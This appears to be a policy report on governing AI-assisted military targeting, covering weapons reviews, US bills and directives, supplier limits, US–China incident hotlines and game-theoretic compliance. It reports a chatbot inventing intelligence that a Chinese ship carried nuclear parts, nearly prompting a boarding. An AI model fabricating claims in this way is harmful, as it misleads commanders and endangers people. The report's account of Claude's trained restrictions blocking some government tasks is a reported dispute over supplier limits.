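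Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the Pentagon waive its ban on lethal autonomous weapons without human judgment only if the system's error rate were no higher than that of trained human operators. This test is fair in principle, but it can mislead when the system assesses far more objects than a person would. Suppose that analysts and software both wrongly flag 5% of civilian objects. An analyst who assesses 500 civilian objects would wrongly flag 25, while software that assesses 100,000 would wrongly flag 5,000. A framework should compare the expected number of wrongful strikes as well as the error rate.

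Another problem with weapons reviews is that software changes after the review. Maven used language models from at least two suppliers in the Iran war. Besides Claude, the government version of Grok contributed to its workflows, according to a sworn Pentagon declaration quoted by Just Security. A review of Maven with one of these models would not establish how it behaves with the other.

The contributor to The Cove asks for a new Article 36 review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. A full legal review of every minor update would be impractical. Armed forces could instead rerun a fixed set of tests after each change and send the system back to the lawyers if its errors had shifted noticeably or the model was new. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon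 system in its own right, which would settle whether decision support needs a review at all.

Recent American practice puts more weight on speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department reissued the guidance in November, so the details may have changed. Ten days may be enough to review a net that catches drones, but for software that learns, a framework would have to state that a new model counts as a material change.

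The Pentagon's rules for code written with AI are a more useful precedent. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 a person has had to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The rules do not cover targeting models, but keeping the same kind of record for them would let an investigator identify which version recommended a strike.

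Outsiders have little chance of knowing whether reviews ever block a weapon. When the Pentagon updated its review process for autonomous weapons in 2023, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). They could have published how many systems were approved, refused and sent back without naming any.

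### Investigating harm and assigning responsibility

Both defence bills in Congress would have the Pentagon collect reports of AI failures. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate committee's version would include unintended behaviour and near misses, and would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. The false report about the Chinese ship seems to belong in such a collection.

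A log of software failures might omit the strike in Minab, since the software did not fail if it correctly warned that records were out of date. Just Security notes that few of the Senate bills require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too heavily on AI, and that none deals with investigations after a strike. Any credible report of civilian casualties should therefore open an investigation, whether or not the software failed. Investigators from outside the responsible command would then ask which systems contributed, what warnings appeared, how long each reviewer had the file open, and whether anyone had objected.

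Schiff's bill would make a named commander legally accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, which prevents people from shifting responsibility to each other or to the software. It could also put the blame on the most junior person who signed off, such as an officer who had 40 seconds per target. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

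Existing law already extends responsibility above the person who approves a strike. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must prevent breaches by their subordinates, and superiors can be responsible if they had information pointing to a breach and failed to take feasible measures. Records make those duties easier to enforce. The reviewer would answer for the approval, the commander for the number of targets demanded per hour, and the official who authorised the system for ignoring its test results.

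### American rules in December 2026

The main American rule is still the January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Those who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. None of these requirements apply to officers reviewing a list from Maven, because Maven falls outside the directive.

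US policy in 2026 has favoured faster adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy called for AI at "wartime speed", and a January 9 order directed the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In April the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to Bloomberg, which saw the text, the doctrine says that humans initiate actions in today's systems and expects a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and says that completely autonomous systems raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. It says that ethical guidelines are necessary but does not provide them.

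Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum holds commanders accountable at every level and calls for training and standard test methods, but it does not require a person to approve a target. It calls for AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and a human on the loop would satisfy that definition.

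Some military leaders sound less eager to use AI than others. WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command. He can foresee AI determining which targets to hit, but said people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it".

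Congress may write a standard into law. The Senate committee's text of June 10 keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility", which means that commanders and operators can supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and understand the context in which it operates. According to Just Security, the text covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, sorts systems into two tiers of risk, and requires training in how to question or override an output. It prohibits autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and drops the waiver in Senator Slotkin's bill. It also bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, one of the three uses that her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) proposed to prohibit.

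The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon, but it would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, ending the exemption for software such as Maven. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this extension a "big change."

Neither bill limits the pace of strikes or specifies how much time or independent evidence a reviewer needs. Neither is law yet. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill in July and had not returned to it by mid-November. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one before January 3, 2027, both bills lapse and the work starts again under Democratic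 chairs. Jack Reed, the likely chair in the Senate, co-wrote the bill on which the committee's text is based.

### Allied and Chinese policy

America's allies have not gone much further in public. Australia requires an Article 36 review at acquisition but has no published operational standard for AI recommendations, so the contributor to The Cove proposes that units write their own procedures. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before approving. In another, the legal officer asks the commander five questions. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence held independently of the AI. The last is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?", and the strike should probably wait if the commander has a good answer.

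China's statements sound stricter but cover less. In a 2021 position paper, it called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. In 2022, it proposed that the CCW ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be terminated, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and because the definition requires all five features, adding an off switch would exempt it. The proposal also does not cover programs that rank targets. China has not published a procedure for officers who review AI-generated targets, so outsiders cannot compare its practice with American practice.

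An agreement on wording alone, such as the understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen, would therefore change little if one side spent ten minutes checking each target and the other spent ten seconds.

### Limits set by suppliers

Some of the limits on American military AI have come from the companies that make it. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to prohibit the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed to use the AI for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, an unprecedented step against an American AI developer.

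In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* adds that the judges cited restrictions trained into Claude, which had already prevented it from doing some tasks for government users. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not a company that openly builds in safety limits.

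The Pentagon's worry is legitimate, because a commander needs to know beforehand when a system will refuse, just as much as when it will mistake a lorry for a launcher. That is a reason to disclose and test a supplier's restrictions, but it doesn't settle who should decide on them. The June memorandum answers that question by directing agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a system on which American forces depend.

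Yet OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain a similar limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July principles, which bar using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions". It is unclear how the Pentagon reconciles these terms with the memorandum. One possible difference is enforcement, since the appeals court stressed that Anthropic could impose its restrictions through the model itself.

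Limits set by AI suppliers are a weak foundation for a framework. A company can change its terms or lose the contract to a less cautious rival, and voters cannot remove its directors. Anthropic's restrictions also would not have kept a school off a target list that an officer approved.

### The case for speed

Armed forces have a serious argument against slower review. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and if an officer spends ten minutes checking the file, the launcher's next rockets may kill the people the strike was meant to protect. The new American targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and enemy advances in AI may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems. Commanders can also lose contact with a weapon when the enemy jams the link, which ARI calls the strongest operational case for autonomy.

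Few people dispute the argument for automatic defence against incoming missiles. Ships and bases have used automatic guns for decades because no person can react in time, and even ARI would exempt such systems from its five-second rule. Missiles are also easier to identify than a man or a warehouse.

Speed is much less necessary for fixed sites, which can make up much of the target list at the start of a war. Staffs can do most of the checking of these sites before the war begins, as they could have done with the building in Minab.

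Hasty review also wastes weapons. In the example, the deferential reviewer's list would take about 5.5 strikes for each military object hit, and the independent reviewer's about 1.6. An air force with a limited number of missiles could destroy more real targets by using the list that took longer to review. Errors can also lead to attacks on friendly forces, as in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down aircraft from their own side.

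Better design can eliminate some delay without removing the person. Scharre points out that people need only authorise a weapon's target, not steer the weapon, so keeping them in the loop often takes little extra time. Where jamming is likely, an officer can approve a particular target before launch and limit where and for how many minutes the weapon may attack it. If the target has moved by the time the weapon arrives, the weapon should abort, even though the armed forces will lose the drone.

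In the few remaining cases, such as the launcher about to fire near a village, the delay from careful review will lead to deaths. A framework could let a commander waive the minimum review time in these cases, provided the commander signs a written reason and an investigator reads it afterwards. The counter-drone memorandum, by contrast, as first issued, required a signed explanation from officials who rejected a request to use a counter-drone system, so refusing took more paperwork than agreeing. A similar rule for targeting would encourage reviewers to approve strikes.

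## How would a crisis caused by an AI error be contained?

Reviewers will miss some errors, and a few of those will lead to strikes on another country's ship, embassy or soldiers. That country's government may then have only hours to decide whether the strike was an accident or a deliberate attack.

### Why an AI error can look deliberate

When software picks the wrong target, the crew, the aircraft and the bomb can all work perfectly, so the strike looks deliberate. A mechanical failure is usually easier to recognize, as when a missile with a broken fin veers off course and lands in a field. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 involved no AI, but it looked deliberate for a similar reason. The crew hit the building they were aiming at, and many people in China could not believe that such an accurate strike was a mistake.

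The side at fault may not understand what happened either. The Americans took 41 days to give Beijing a formal explanation of the embassy bombing. Tenet (1999), in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, told Congress that the CIA had no procedural guidelines for officers involved in targeting, which may have made the mistake harder to reconstruct. According to the CIA's *Delegation to Go to Beijing Regarding Chinese Embassy Belgrade Bombing* (1999), officials were still discussing who should present the findings nearly four weeks after the strike. On June 17, Pickering (1999), in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, explained the flawed databases and faulty checks to the Chinese government. The Independent reported that Chinese state television responded with a 15-minute rebuttal and that the foreign ministry called the explanation unconvincing.

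An AI error could take even longer to explain, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the model's answer. If an enemy fed the model false data, the enemy intended the strike, but the government that carried it out did not. A government may honestly deny an error at first and have to retract the denial days later.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

American and Soviet leaders had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, their messages travelled far too slowly. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and that the ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat on the way.

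Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline. It was a teleprinter circuit, though popular culture depicts it as a red telephone. The circuit ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and supplied the other with the coding tapes for its messages. Each also promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government.

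Operators exchanged test messages around the clock, but almost four years passed before a leader needed the hotline. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records the first substantive message, from the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin, at 7:59 a.m. on June 5, 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War. Kosygin and Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days. The Americans used some of theirs to explain what their fleet was doing in the Mediterranean.

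Washington wanted to reserve the hotline for fast-moving military crises, but saw no need to list every such situation in advance. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, argue that Moscow used the line much more broadly than the 1963 agreement intended. The lack of a strict list probably helped, because one might have led to quarrels about whether a message was allowed.

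The hotline was for leaders. A declassified paper in the National Security Archive (1977) shows that outgoing American messages needed the president's authorization, given directly or through one of three senior officials. This procedure suits a message about a war but is slow for a warning about a stray drone. The two countries later added lower-level channels. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents, and in 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), they extended the centres' role to cyber incidents in 2013.

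### Why the naval agreement lasted

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement set rules for the captains of American and Soviet warships, which had been crowding and sometimes bumping each other. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the ships were to stop simulating attacks and shining spotlights on each other's bridges, use standard signals, and keep clear of carriers that were launching aircraft. Incidents then fell dramatically in number and severity, according to a book review published by Air University, although U.S.-Soviet relations were also improving at the time.

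The annual review meeting did much to preserve the agreement. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the meeting survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around one vessel, the *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review in Moscow, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the delegation went. The Americans declined the lavish social programme, and the Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded anyone.

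Complaints at these meetings changed behaviour on both sides. The American navy secretary said in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after his delegation raised them, and that the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Privacy helped, because an admiral is unlikely to admit a violation in public. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promise to punish the pilot.

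The agreement covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet vessels rammed two American warships that were sailing close to Crimea to assert a right of passage. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it covered weapons but not the intelligence reports that direct them.

### American calls to Beijing

In 1998 the United States and China set up a presidential telephone link and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which provides for regular talks about safety at sea. Their defence ministries set up the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews how China has responded to American attempts to make contact. The table adds details from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, and from the research institute Pacific Forum (2022).

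| Year | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Bill Clinton asks for help in dissuading Pakistan from nuclear tests | The call goes through |
| 1999 | Bombing of the Belgrade embassy | Jiang Zemin refuses Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | Collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter | No answer for 12 or 24 hours, depending on the account |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them; the defence link apparently stays unused |
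| 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley cannot reach anyone |
| 2023 | Americans shoot down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister declines the call |

China's silence seems to be mostly deliberate. Freeman and McFarland explain that Beijing sees crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the Americans to sail and fly closer to China because they can call if something goes wrong. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which a quick call could waste. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* concludes that Beijing ignores a call when it sees no immediate danger of escalation and responds when it does. The 2020 call fits this pattern, since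 Chinese officers feared an attack.

Even when Chinese officials want to respond to a foreign government, they rarely speak to it until the top leadership has settled the answer, which can take days. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the only Chinese military communication lines that work immediately are those between local commanders on the Indian border.

The defence link normally requires 48 hours' notice for a call, a rule its critics often mention. A later annex, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, waives that notice in a crisis and lets either side offer a stand-in if the requested official is unavailable. But the side that receives the request still has 24 hours to reply and may refuse, so shortening the notice period further would not have connected the call about the balloon.

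The MMCA copied much of the 1972 naval agreement, including private annual meetings, but has worked less well. The Soviet and American navies both wanted to sail freely around the world and disagreed mainly about how their ships should behave around each other. China objects to American forces being near its coast at all, so safer encounters do not settle the dispute. Winkler gives two other reasons. The 1972 agreement was between governments, whereas the MMCA is between defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. Each side also now tends to publicise the other's dangerous manoeuvres, which makes a private admission of fault less likely.

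Some analysts concluded that Washington should not try to copy the Soviet agreement. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that the two countries' readings of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. Yet the MMCA has survived every suspension, and Global Times reports that delegations met under it twice in 2026. Robson reported in Stars and Stripes that a Pentagon official in July called communication between the two armed forces "stronger than it has been in years". Communication is easy to maintain in such a year, so this is a good time to agree on rules for periods when relations are worse.

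### Proposals for AI incidents

The first proposals concerned drones and other autonomous systems. The US National Security Commission on AI suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 naval rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined such measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021) and applied them to uncrewed vehicles in Asia in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). A $100,000 grant paid for a workshop on the idea. One participant, quoted in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, believed people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

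An agreement on autonomous incidents would need to make at least one change to the naval rules. A captain can hail another ship and ask what it is doing, but nobody is aboard a drone boat to answer, so its owner would have to provide a contact who can explain its behaviour or stop it. Such rules would help with a drone that drifts towards a destroyer, but they would not have applied to the Chinese ship, which crewed aircraft and a human boarding party were about to intercept.

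Ruhl makes a broader proposal for an AI hotline, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines, together with an agreement modelled on the nuclear accident rules of 1971. If a group of American drones lost contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, the United States could tell China that their actions were unintended. The agreement could also provide for advance notice when a state deploys new AI-enabled military systems.

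Two more recent proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body based on the MMCA. It would agree on definitions of AI incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups on military and non-military matters, with technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives among the members. Existing defence channels would handle military AI problems in the physical world.

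The other proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, recommends a voluntary, bilateral channel for sharing factual technical information, not for assigning blame or swapping intelligence. Three tiers would determine when and how the two sides use it. Officials would use it regularly for minor matters so that it works when they need it. Elmgren and Koh would put it in civilian agencies because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. The State Department could run the American end with the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the internet regulator.

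They provisionally define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This definition fits a stolen model or an AI-driven attack on power grids, but it fits the ship case badly, because the remedy there was to recall a few aircraft. A purely civilian line would also have depended on a special operations command reporting its own mistake to the State Department.

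The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian non-profit, emphasises practice. In the full title of their essay *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". According to IST's *Ahead of Beijing*, the institute has also adapted intelligence agencies' methods of spotting warning signs to the loss of control over AI. A duty officer could use a list of such signs to know what to look for before any damage occurs. Another IST project, CATALINK, aims to build a communications system that keeps working in a crisis.

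Chinese scholars have made compatible suggestions. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, would use a channel only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading, and leave blame for later. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual reporting of safety incidents but says China would not accept a framework that the United States alone had defined. Her colleague Shen Yi says in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that cooperation need not involve sharing military models or sensitive data.

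### A working channel

The rules below combine parts of these proposals with what the older lines suggest. The time limits are starting points for negotiation.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Incident | An AI error, misuse or compromise that has contributed, or may have contributed, to a military act or order affecting the other state's people, property or forces |
| Threshold for immediate notice | Somebody has suffered harm, or the other state could see the act and mistake it for hostility |
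| Who answers | A civilian and a military duty desk in each capital, staffed day and night, with every message going to both |
| Authentication | Numbered text messages with digital signatures, using keys exchanged in person |
| First message | What happened, where and when, what the sender has stopped, what it does not know, and when it will write again |
| Deadlines | A first message within an hour of suspecting an error, an acknowledgement within 15 minutes, and updates every four hours |
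| Pause | The sender halts operations that rely on the same output or system for 24 hours, and can renew the pause |
| Later explanation | A written technical account within 30 days |
| Exercises | Daily test messages and two joint drills a year |

The definition includes errors that "may have" contributed because it could take weeks to be certain. It also covers chatbots and ranking software, whatever the armed forces call them. It does not require immediate notice of near misses that the other side could not have noticed. Governments would be reluctant to report these straight away, but each could bring a selection to a private review twice a year.

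Two desks are necessary, one civilian and one military, because different bodies hold the authority and the expertise. Asia Society finds that in both countries the bodies that know most about testing AI often lack the power to make decisions, while those with power lack the knowledge. A civilian desk could keep working if military relations broke down, and a military desk can find out what an aircraft is doing. Each would need a technical specialist on call. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington already combines civilian and military leadership, with a director from the State Department and a military officer as deputy.

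Text suits Beijing's way of working because nobody has to improvise a reply to a foreign general. Freeman and McFarland, drawing on Ruhl, recommend a way to acknowledge a message without formally answering it. The duty officer would only confirm receipt, under a standing order, so the sender would know within minutes that the warning had arrived. Text is also safer than a voice call now that AI can imitate a defence minister's voice. A digital signature shows which desk sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, and numbering the messages would reveal whether one was missing.

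The first message should be short enough to send without two days of redrafting by lawyers and press officers. Qi suggests including the time window, the sector affected, signs of possible spoofing and the steps taken to contain the problem. The message should not state a cause with confidence, because an early explanation such as "our chatbot invented it" may turn out to be wrong. After an hour, the sender can safely say "We believe software contributed to this."

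The pause applies to the sender because its system is the one in doubt. If a targeting program has just mistaken a Chinese ship for an Iranian one, its other ship identifications that day are suspect too. The sender's forces could still defend themselves and carry out operations that do not depend on the program. The receiving state would have no duty to reduce its military readiness, although it could offer to keep its own ships away for a few hours.

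The explanation due within 30 days would describe how the error got through each check, without revealing the model, its data or its exact weaknesses. If investigators haven't finished by then, the government could send the findings it has. Drills should include scenarios in which the communication line fails, a third country forges a message, or one side falsely claims a malfunction.

### The ship case, replayed

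In this version of the spring 2026 case, the mistaken report and the American aircraft come from the real events, and everything else is invented. Times are local to the Gulf, eight hours ahead of Washington and four hours behind Beijing.

At 06:00 a regional headquarters receives the report that a Chinese ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon. The report does not mention a chatbot. The commander orders an interception for the early afternoon. Nobody knows there has been an error, so nobody has a reason to use the channel.

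Aircraft take off at 11:00. By 11:40 the ship's captain has seen two of them circling and telephoned the shipping company, which alerts the Foreign Ministry in Beijing.

At 12:30 (04:30 in Washington), the Chinese desk asks through the channel whether the Americans intend to stop the ship and on what grounds. The American duty officer acknowledges the message at 12:40 but doesn't answer it, since a truthful answer might let a real smuggler throw the cargo overboard. But when a question arrives about an operation in progress, a standing order requires the command to trace the main evidence to its original source before acting.

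At 13:30 an intelligence officer finds that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot and that the intercepted manifest does not support it. Ten minutes later the commander stops the boarding party, recalls the aircraft and suspends every other operation that relies on a report from the same chatbot.

The first message goes to Beijing at 14:10:

> Our aircraft approached your ship today because of a report about its cargo. We now believe the report was wrong and that software contributed to the error. We have cancelled the operation and the aircraft are leaving. We are checking whether the same error affects anything else. We will write again by 18:10.

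The Chinese desk confirms receipt at 14:15 without comment. At 18:10 the Americans report that all the aircraft have landed and that they have withdrawn two other reports, neither about China. A formal Chinese protest arrives the following evening, about 30 hours after the first message. The delay does no harm, because Beijing has known since 14:15 that the aircraft were leaving. Four weeks later the Americans send a three-page account of how the report got through, and the two sides discuss it at the next private review.

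The standing order to trace the evidence matters most in this version because it requires the second look that may have been luck in the real case. Without the order, the duty officer might have asked the command, heard that the intelligence was solid and told Beijing so. The chatbot's mistake would then have reached Beijing through the channel with a government's authority behind it.

The timing could also have been worse. If the boarding party had been on deck by 12:30, the pause would have meant ending the search and leaving the crew and cargo alone while officers checked the evidence. If a sailor had already been shot, the message would have had to include that, and a Chinese warship might have been on its way before anyone in Beijing read the message.

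### Admissions, false claims and cut lines

When a government admits an error, its rival can publish the message, demand compensation or mock the country's technology. The rules can limit this by keeping messages confidential and providing that a first message is not an admission of legal liability. Neither rule would stop a government that badly wanted to embarrass the other. But secrecy is a poor alternative, since insiders told CNN about the ship within months. Officials who keep quiet should weigh the harm from an early admission against the harm from a later leak, when the rival will also ask why nobody told it.

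False claims of malfunction are harder to deal with. A state could sink a ship on purpose and then blame the software. Suppose the other government initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If the state would always report a real accident, but would also claim one after half of its deliberate attacks, its claim raises the probability of an accident to only 67%. If it would claim an accident after every attack, the probability stays at 50%.

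The sender's next actions are better evidence. Suppose it immediately withdraws its forces and sends digital fingerprints of its log files, which would expose later tampering. If honest senders do this 80% of the time and dishonest ones 10%, the probability of an accident rises from 67% to 94%. A patient liar could still prepare false logs in advance, so the rules should hold a state responsible for what its software destroys even if it says the attack was an accident. The state would still owe compensation, as the United States paid China $28 million for the embassy in Belgrade. The private reviews would also count each state's malfunction claims, because a third claim in a year involving the same country's ships would deserve very little belief.

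Duty officers using the channel should not have to settle questions of intent. They can establish whether aircraft have turned back without agreeing on why they took off. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, cites a 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets online with the intent of helping one's own companies. It soon failed, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

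Beijing might cut the line, as it has cut others. A civilian host may help less than Elmgren and Koh hope, because the calls Jiang refused in 1999 came from a president rather than a general. Some safeguards are still worth having. The two presidents could sign the agreement on behalf of their governments, and it could require 30 days' written notice before either side closes its desk, so that cancelling talks would not also close the channel. Unofficial contacts can serve as a backup. Freeman and McFarland credit them with passing Chinese fears to the Pentagon in 2020, before Milley's call.

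None of this would force China to reply, so the channel has to be useful without a reply. A text message can still arrive when one side declines to pick up the phone. China has been most willing to listen when it feared an attack, and after an AI error its leaders would want to know above all whether more strikes were coming. In the first message, the sender should therefore state what has stopped before discussing who was at fault.

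## Would rival states accept a framework, and could compliance be checked?

A government that warns its rival about a software error can benefit even if the rival never replies. But an army that slows its targeting to take more care may lose ground to an enemy that doesn't. Before accepting a rule that requires such care, a government will want to know whether its rival would follow it too.

### What each side stands to gain

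Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to review every target properly or to cut the reviews short. Each starts with 12 points. If only one side cuts its reviews, it gains 4 points from its greater speed and the careful side loses 6. An accidental war would cost each side 100 points, so each percentage point of risk costs them 1 point on average. The yearly risk is 1% if both are careful, 3% if only one is, and 8% if neither is. (All the numbers are invented.)

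| | B reviews properly | B cuts reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews properly | A 11, B 11 | A 3, B 13 |
| A cuts reviews | A 13, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

A does better by cutting its reviews whatever B does. It gets 13 points instead of 11 if B keeps its reviews, and 4 instead of 3 if B cuts them. B is in the same position, so both cut and get 4 points each, when both would have got 11 by keeping their reviews. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes one about limits on autonomous weapons, in which a defence minister's worst outcome is to accept limits while the rival quietly accelerates. Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, used the same term to explain why neither the United States nor China signed the A Coruña declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

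A higher estimate of the risk changes the result. If one side's haste raises the risk of war to 6% instead of 3%, a side that cuts its reviews while the other does not gets 10 points, less than the 11 it would get by staying careful. This creates a trust dilemma, in which neither side wants to cut first but each would still cut if it expected the other to (4 points against 0). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes earlier work that classes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma too, because racing makes a great-power war or a loss of control more likely. Targeting software is less dangerous, so the same reasoning applies only if leaders believe that a targeting error could start a war. Risk briefings inform that belief, so they also matter for diplomacy.

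Even in a trust dilemma, A needs a lot of confidence in B. If B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 11*p* points to A on average, and cutting reviews is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so being careful is worth more only if *p* is above 80%.

Inspections can provide some of that confidence, and they don't have to be perfect. In the original table, A gains 2 points by secretly cutting its reviews for a year. If B finds out and cuts its own reviews the next year, A gets 4 points instead of 11, a loss of 7. A can expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds two in seven, about 29%. Küsters and Conradie also argue that checks only have to be reliable enough to make cheating disadvantageous. They point out, though, that this works only if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. A government that expects to be at war next month will not care much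 about losing 7 points next year.

Several components of a framework avoid the dilemma because a state gains from them whatever its rival does. A minister who knows that a system is usually wrong in towns will waste fewer missiles, and labelling AI-written intelligence protects the army that reads it. A state that promptly gives notice of an error protects itself from retaliation. In a Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recommend "parallel" steps of this kind, which each country takes for its own reasons. They cite the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, in which neither president's restraint depended on the other's. Limits on the pace of strikes come closest to a real dilemma, mainly for urgent targets such as mobile launchers.

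### Why software is harder to check than missiles

There is no measurement for AI comparable to the one inspectors used under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

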